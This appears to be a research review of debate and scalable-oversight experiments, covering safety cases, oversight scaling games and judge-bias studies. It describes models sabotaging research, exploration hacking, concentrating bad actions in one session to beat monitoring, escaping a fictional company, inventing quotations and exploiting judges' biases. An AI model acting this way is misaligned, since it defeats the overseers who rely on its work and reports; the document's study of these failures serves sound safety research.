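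The main danger is that the model sabotages the research, for example by faking results. The sketch relies on a proof that the rules of debate reward correct answers, and on prover-estimator debate to rule out obfuscation. Experiments would have to establish the rest:

1. The debaters have learned to play well. Developers can see when further training stops bringing gains, but they also need evidence that no much better strategy remains undiscovered.
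2. The model did not hold back during training. A model might avoid trying some strategies, such as counterarguments it doesn't want people to know about, so that training never reinforces them. This is called exploration hacking. One test is to freeze Alice and train Bob to beat her, because her reward should hardly fall if she was already facing the strongest opposition he could offer.
3. True answers in the field have arguments that people can follow, and small errors don't overturn them. A researcher's hunch that a project is promising may be right and still be hard to defend step by step.
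4. The people who judge the final steps don't make systematic mistakes. Random mistakes should average out, but shared biases would not. Developers can compare judges with known answers in mathematics, though people may judge other subjects less well.
5. The model that stands in for the human judges during training copies them faithfully.
6. After training, the model keeps behaving as it did in training.
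7. The mistakes it still makes can't add up to serious harm.

Buhl and colleagues do not think current techniques can support a strong argument of this kind. They consider exploration hacking a major gap because they don't know how to get a reliable guarantee against it. A debater could also still succeed by changing the meaning of a word from one branch to another, as in the iceberg debate, because prover-estimator debate has no cross-examination.

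A model might debate honestly in training but behave differently once people rely on it, or it might meet unfamiliar questions. Buhl and colleagues propose continuing the training during use. Debates would evaluate every answer and action, and the model would be updated regularly using the same reward. Developers would have to show that the updates come often enough and reach all copies in use. This protects only against harm that takes many bad actions, because an update comes too late if a single action can cause a disaster.

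Suppose the model takes 200 actions per session, 1 percent of them are bad, and effective sabotage takes at least 10 bad actions. If the mistakes are independent, about 4 in 100,000 sessions will contain that many. A model that wanted to cause harm could keep the same average error rate but behave well in most sessions and concentrate its bad actions in one. Developers therefore need evidence about how the mistakes are distributed as well as how many there are. Resetting the data center makes it harder for the model to coordinate between sessions. Developers would also hold several debates about the finished paper and use it only if it passed all of them.

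*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases more broadly for departing from practice in safety-critical industries. Engineers there use a safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life, whereas AI researchers have tended to write arguments that justify a finished system at release. Part of the debate-based case would extend into deployment because training would continue, but the sketch doesn't cover how developers would design the model before debate training starts.

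## Which assumptions changed, and whether the tests still bear on the proposals

A safety case like the one Buhl and colleagues sketched would rest on experiments, and nearly every experiment so far has changed the 2018 proposals in some way. Some changes were unavoidable because no model in 2018 could sustain an argument. Others made results easier to score. A change matters if it biases the results, so it helps to know the direction and size of each bias.

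| Assumption in 2018 | What most language-model experiments did instead | Designs that kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Lying is harder than refuting a lie, given a good enough human judge | A weaker model judges, and the debaters often have a text that it can't see | People judged the New York debates, some of Khan and colleagues' debates, and the 2026 debates of Carro and colleagues, which had no hidden text |
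| Debaters choose their answers and may agree | Researchers give one debater the true answer and the other a false one | Partly: the critic may agree in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, and Jiang and colleagues let models switch sides |
| Debate is necessary only in training | Researchers hold debates between finished models and score the verdicts | Kenton and colleagues scored solutions that the trained model wrote before any criticism |
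| Agents start from random behavior | Models arrive with pretraining on human writing, and usually with training to be helpful | None with language models; the learner in the 2018 amplification puzzles did |
| A person can divide a hard task, and a person with several copies of a model beats one copy | A program divides the task | Ought's volunteers divided questions themselves; Bowman and colleagues' participants had one assistant and did better than it did alone |
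| A model can learn what the user wants, and judging outcomes is easier than producing them | Researchers use tasks with known answers, often a choice between two | People rated open-ended work in the projects on book summaries and critiques |
| Agents may act in an environment | Models answer questions or write a short program | None of the debate experiments |

Debate accounts for most of the experiments, so most of what researchers know about these changes concerns debate.

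### Knowing more instead of thinking better

Debate has helped judges much more when the debaters had read something the judge hadn't than when nothing was hidden. Experiments that hide a text from the judge probably overstate how much debate would help a judge who can see everything the debaters see. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal suggest that some of the earlier gains came from debaters retrieving evidence, since the gains shrink when the judge can read the passage too.

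Jiang and colleagues go further and call information asymmetry "a poor proxy for capability asymmetry." They argue that lacking information and lacking reasoning ability make different things difficult. Someone who has never studied chemistry can still notice that the fourth step of an argument contradicts the second, while a chemist who knows all the relevant facts can accept a false conclusion if the mistake lies deeper in the reasoning than she can follow. Hiding a text could therefore also make debate look worse than it is, because it leaves the judge with little to reason about. On present evidence, this effect is smaller than the one that makes debate look better.

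Hiding information from the judge makes experiments easier, but it also reflects a real problem. In his 2022 interview with Filan, Irving imagined a model that has analyzed 100 terabytes of data to answer one question. Nobody could read all of that, so the best the model can do is show a person the part that matters most. The 2018 paper gives a similar example, in which the question is whether a ten-billion-pixel picture of the sky supports a theory about the early universe. Future systems will know things their supervisors don't, and reading-comprehension debates are a fair test of whether an opponent can bring out the important evidence. We learn little from them about a judge who has all the evidence and still can't follow the argument.

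Experiments without a hidden text have to find debaters who are better than the judge, and the gap is usually modest, while the proposals are meant for much wider gaps. Carro and colleagues chose debaters and judges by their rankings on public leaderboards, which they acknowledge is a limited measure. The solver in Kenton and colleagues' training runs began slightly below its judge on the same problems and finished about eight percentage points above it.

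### What happens as the gap widens

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how oversight changes with the gap in capability between the overseer and the system it oversees. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which oversees, and a Houdini, which is usually more capable and tries to defeat the oversight. Every model played both parts against every other. The researchers used the results to calculate two Elo ratings for each model, one as Guard and one as Houdini, and compared them with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better response.

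The researchers expected skill at a game to depend on general ability in three stages. Below some level of ability, a player is hopeless, like a toddler at chess. Above a higher level, extra ability adds nothing, as in tic-tac-toe, where two perfect players always tie. Between those levels, skill rises in a straight line with ability. A simple counting game with a known winning strategy showed roughly this pattern, and the researchers then fitted lines of this shape to four oversight games.

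In one of these games, debate, the judge was the Guard and the debaters were the Houdinis. On questions about common misconceptions, better models made better judges, while the debaters' rating stayed flat. Engels and colleagues expected the flat rating, since the debaters argue against each other. They consider the result promising, because a judge that specializes in oversight might remain accurate even when the debaters are very persuasive. They found similar patterns on QuALITY and on logic puzzles, but on a set of yes-or-no questions, ability had almost no effect.

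They then asked how far a chain of overseers could reach, with each trusted model overseeing a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the overseer of the next. This is close to the induction that Leike and colleagues had hoped for in recursive reward modeling. The chain works only if every step does, so its chance of success is the product

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the probability that the Guard wins one step. Suppose that a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, and that each extra point of general ability is worth one point in the game. Against a Houdini that is 400 points more capable, the advantage is gone and the Guard wins half the time. With an intermediate model in the middle, each Guard faces a Houdini only 200 points above it and wins 76 percent of the time, so both steps succeed 58 percent of the time. With four steps, each is safer, at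 85 percent, but all four succeed only 52 percent of the time. In this example two steps are best.

At a general gap of 400 points, people would prefer the stronger model's answers about 91 percent of the time. For that gap, Engels and colleagues estimate the best achievable rates for the four games:

| Game | Guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the true answer | 51.7% |
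| Mafia | Five villagers find the one player who is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Notice hidden harmful behavior in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI system from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

At this distance, debate is hardly better than guessing. It looks far better than the rest because a judge who flips a coin is right half the time, while a random player almost never wins the other games.

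These figures are rough because they rest on linear fits to the results of existing models. The models were also instructed to deceive and had not been trained to win. Training might produce more effective deceivers, but also better judges. The researchers studied each step of a chain in isolation, although in practice a mistake at one step could make a mistake at the next more likely.

### Giving the debaters their answers

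Assigning one debater the truth and the other a falsehood helps debate by making consultancy an easy baseline to beat. Debate's advantage can disappear when the consultant defends its own answer, as it did in Google DeepMind's tests with questions about an article hidden from the judge.

Assigning sides may also weaken the debater who defends the wrong answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, argue that this debater is lying only if it believes the answer is wrong. If it believes the answer is right, it can argue as well as its honest opponent. They therefore measured beliefs first. They asked four models 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions five times each, and kept the 145 on which every model held to its view when they reworded the question. In the debates, models won more often when defending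 the position they had originally taken. Some of the truth's advantage in other experiments may therefore come from models arguing less persuasively against what they believe.

Letting models choose their side does not guarantee that they argue for what they believe. Before each debate in which the speakers took turns, the researchers described to the debater a judge whose outlook conflicted with the debater's own belief, then asked which side it wanted. Models mostly picked the side that would suit the judge. The questions have no agreed answer, so the experiment can't show how often a model would give up a true answer for one the judge prefers, a choice debaters would face if they were free to pick their sides. When GPT-5 compared arguments by the same model on the same question, it rated those written against the model's own belief as better, particularly in clarity and relevance, even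 though they persuaded the judge less.

Letting debaters choose their own positions also creates a practical problem. Carro and colleagues worried that their debaters, trained to be truthful, would drift toward one shared position and express it in different words. To keep the two sides apart, they required each debater's arguments to be consistent with a general view of the topic. Wei Dai had raised this difficulty in 2018, asking what honest debaters would have left to discuss. In preliminary training runs, Kenton and colleagues allowed draws, which is the nearest thing to letting both players agree. The results were similar to or worse than those of training without a critic.

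So assigning answers probably makes debate look better than it would be with debaters willing to lie. It also prevents the outcome Irving and colleagues hoped for, in which both agents give the true answer.

### Replacing the human judge

The 2018 proposal also had a model judge most debates, but that model was trained to predict human verdicts. Irving and colleagues noted that researchers could check it by showing the same debate to the model and to a person. Arnesen and colleagues' judge had some training of this kind. Most other model judges have been weaker models that were simply told to decide.

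The 2026 study by Carro and colleagues comes closest to the check that the 2018 paper described. People became more accurate after the debates, while most model judges did not. The two groups started at such different levels of accuracy that the results don't directly show how much replacing human judges with models changes the outcome. The results do make it risky to use a model's verdicts to predict human ones, and poor results with model judges may underestimate how well people would do.

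People have exploitable weaknesses too, as Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They had models debate four detective stories with known culprits, one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a particular habit of mind:

- returning to the first information the reader received
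- adding length
- using technical-sounding language
- slipping in a logical fallacy

Each of 369 participants read one debate and named the culprit. The rewriting moved verdicts toward the manipulated side by an average of 8.6 points, with an uncertainty range of 2.9 to 14.2, whether that side was right or wrong. None of the four techniques had a statistically significant effect when analyzed separately.

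Two features of the design probably make the effect larger than it would be in a real debate. Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it swung the verdict of at least one of six language models and no model's verdict moved the other way. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent, whose role is to answer bad arguments, could not point out the new fallacies. However, these tricks came from a short style guide, and a debater trained against human judges for months could find better ones.

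The screening step selected debates that swayed models, and these debates also swayed people. Models and people therefore seem to share some weaknesses as judges, and experiments with model judges can at least help find those.

Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge that their judge and solver had similar architectures and training data, while a person overseeing a superhuman system shares neither with it. The failures could therefore be of a different kind. They add that AI companies may well use each generation of models to judge the next, and if so, a weaker model is a more realistic judge than a human. This justifies their setup for studying automated training, but it doesn't show that a chain of such judges would still reflect what people want.

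### Light training instead of near-optimal play

The 2018 claims about debate concern Nash equilibria. But debaters with no debate training, or only a couple of short rounds of it, have had little chance to learn what fools a particular judge. The judge is therefore likely to be more accurate than if the debaters had trained for a long time.

Debate's advantage over other methods can grow even if debate gets worse, because the other methods get worse too. In Kenton and colleagues' runs, the benefit of a critic grew during training as the solver without one learned to exploit the judge. A test before training would have missed most of that benefit.

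Early tests can also mislead us about why a method works. Several experiments without training suggested that much of the benefit of debate comes from putting two cases side by side. Kenton and colleagues tried something similar in training, showing the judge two solutions from separate attempts at the same problem. The solver learned to exploit this judge faster than a judge that saw a single solution, because the judge based its preference on things other than correctness. Asking the solver to write its solution in numbered steps, which should make checking easier, also gave worse results than the baseline. A format that helps a judge evaluate a single transcript may stop helping once a model is trained against that judge.

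Nobody has shown that a language-model debate reached an equilibrium. The steady win rates in Kenton and colleagues' runs are consistent with one, but win rates can also level off because the training method can't find a better strategy. The runs still bear on one of Irving and colleagues' original hopes, that debate would produce agents about as strong as agents trained without safety measures. The debate-trained solver came within three points of one trained on the correct answers, even though sharing one network between solver and critic may have slowed both.

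### Debaters who already know how to persuade

An agent that starts with random behavior learns only from playing the game. A language model has already been trained on a large part of what people have written, including advertising, legal argument and propaganda, and has usually then been trained to give pleasing and truthful answers. This could distort the results in either direction, because the model's rhetorical skill would help it debate dishonestly from the first round, while its training in honesty would hold it back.

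There is evidence for both effects, but no experiment has separated their sizes, and it is hard to see how one could, since nobody trains a fluent debater from scratch. Liu and colleagues got a model to manipulate persuasively by prompting it with only definitions, criteria and example sentences. The critic in Kenton and colleagues' runs began inventing quotations with no example to copy. Those runs are only mild evidence about honesty, because the dishonesty that the reward overrode came from an instruction.

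Pretraining also changes what debate has to accomplish. In 2018 debate was supposed to make agents both capable and honest. Today's models get most of their ability from pretraining, so debate only has to get them to use it truthfully. This is easier in one way, because the truth may already be somewhere in the model, but harder in another, because the model was trained on text that includes many successful lies. Irving and colleagues could hope that dishonesty would never become established in their agents.

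### Questions instead of actions

Irving and colleagues started with questions and treated acting in the world as an extension, while Leike and colleagues treated it as the main case. Their agent takes an action, observes what happens and acts again, and the user judges the outcome. Leike and colleagues list failures that a system can show only if it has something to act on, such as causing side effects, cutting corners when its supervisor is absent, breaking out of its confinement, and creating other agents to pursue its goals, so a model that answers questions about short stories has no opportunity to show them.

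Question-answering also weakens the assumption that checking work is easier than doing it. Leike and colleagues had made an exception for yes-or-no questions that come without an explanation. Debate supplies an explanation, but the judge often still rules only on the answer. Kenton and colleagues noticed that in their math problems, a critic might expose a bad step even though the final answer could still be right. To be sure, the judge would have to solve the problem, which is much harder than confirming that one step is wrong. Their experiment may therefore understate what debate could do if judges ruled on the quality of the reasoning.

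Language models now write and run code on their own for hours at a time. Leike and colleagues had expected reinforcement learning to cover essentially all valuable work done with a mouse and keyboard, so in this respect the field has reached the setting they described. Actions again depend on earlier ones, some mistakes can't be undone, and there are outcomes to inspect, such as whether a program works. Debate experiments have not moved to this setting. Kenton and colleagues mention long records of a coding agent's work only as an example of material for later research. The closest of Engels and colleagues' games is the wargame, in which one model lists five actions a month for five imaginary months and another decides what happens. Engels and colleagues note that role-playing an escape is very different from escaping.

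Holding one debate for each action, as the 2018 paper proposed, would take a lot of judging. If an agent took 500 actions in an afternoon and each debate ran to 900 words, the length that Khan and colleagues' judges read, the transcripts would total 450,000 words. Models would have to judge nearly all of the debates, which brings back the doubts about model judges. The 2018 paper also lets debaters reveal small parts of an answer that is too long to read, such as a hundred-page summary. This may work better for agents, because the record of an afternoon's work would be similarly long.

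If a supervisor hasn't read an agent's record, the hidden-text experiments become more relevant than they looked. The supervisor is like a judge who hasn't read the story, and two models that have read the record can quote the lines that matter. A program can verify a quotation from a story. With an agent's record, somebody would also have to make sure that the agent can't alter it, and even a complete record wouldn't list what the agent should have done but didn't.

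### The dispute over what the tests show

Kenton and colleagues argue that experiments like theirs are informative, and say their results make debate training look more feasible. They also argue that debate has a better chance than other remedies of keeping up with stronger models, because the model's own ability helps the judge. In an earlier interview with Filan, Irving said he wanted to try such schemes on early systems to reduce uncertainty. He hoped to end up with a game that is safe because both sides play it well, and would not feel safe if the only protection were that a malicious debater understood people poorly.

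The case against this view starts with the same team's caveats. Their evidence comes from mathematics, where a proof or an answer is a firm reference point. In subjects without one, they expect it to be much harder to tell sound arguments from plausible or flattering ones. Their game also needed a word limit to stay balanced, and they consider it essential to find a less restrictive fix. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal likewise treat transfer from code and logic to less checkable work as a hypothesis. On this reading, an informative test can rule a design out, but passing it gives much less support for relying on the design.

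Critics have long worried that nobody can practice overseeing superhuman systems with models that are worse than people at most things. That was a strong objection to the book project, where the model wrote worse summaries than its labelers did. Jiang and colleagues make a newer version of this objection. They call the hidden text an artificial barrier and present a proof that, if the judge is weak enough, letting two models work out their disagreement is at least as accurate as letting them debate.

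The worry about subhuman models has weakened. Models now outperform non-experts on many questions, so researchers can run sandwiching experiments and debates between models that are better than the judge, without hiding information from the judge. But better models won't change the fact that scoring an experiment requires someone to know the right answer, while the proposals are meant for tasks where nobody does. Every test therefore uses tasks that don't need the method, since, as Kenton and colleagues remark, one would simply train on the answers if they were available.

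Like the accompanying experiments, the proof assumes that both models act in good faith. It also doesn't establish how weak the judge has to be before cooperation works better, so it can't determine which method suits a given person and a given model.

Work on weak-to-strong generalization raises a different possibility, that supervision need not be right very often. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on answers from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability. GPT-4 did better than its teacher, but worse than it would have with correct answers. A strong model may already be able to do a task, so that imperfect labels are enough to specify which task is wanted. In 2024, Hunter Lang, David Sontag and Aravindan Vijayaraghavan worked out mathematical conditions under which a student corrects its teacher's mistakes. On this view, a model trained on the decisions of a judge who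 is wrong in a quarter of all debates might still be excellent.

Irving and colleagues anticipated part of this in 2018, when they wrote that a model learning from labels can't go beyond them "except by removing unsystematic errors." A model can't learn a judge's scattered mistakes, so it has to learn what the correct verdicts have in common. But if the judge reliably prefers longer answers, a capable model will learn to write longer answers.

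In the runs of Kenton and colleagues, the solver was for a while more accurate than the judge whose verdicts trained it, even without a critic. Its accuracy then fell as it learned to exploit the judge's consistent mistakes. Weak-to-strong generalization may therefore allow individual verdicts to be less accurate, but reinforcement learning still rewards the solver for exploiting repeated errors, and the opponent is there to prevent that.
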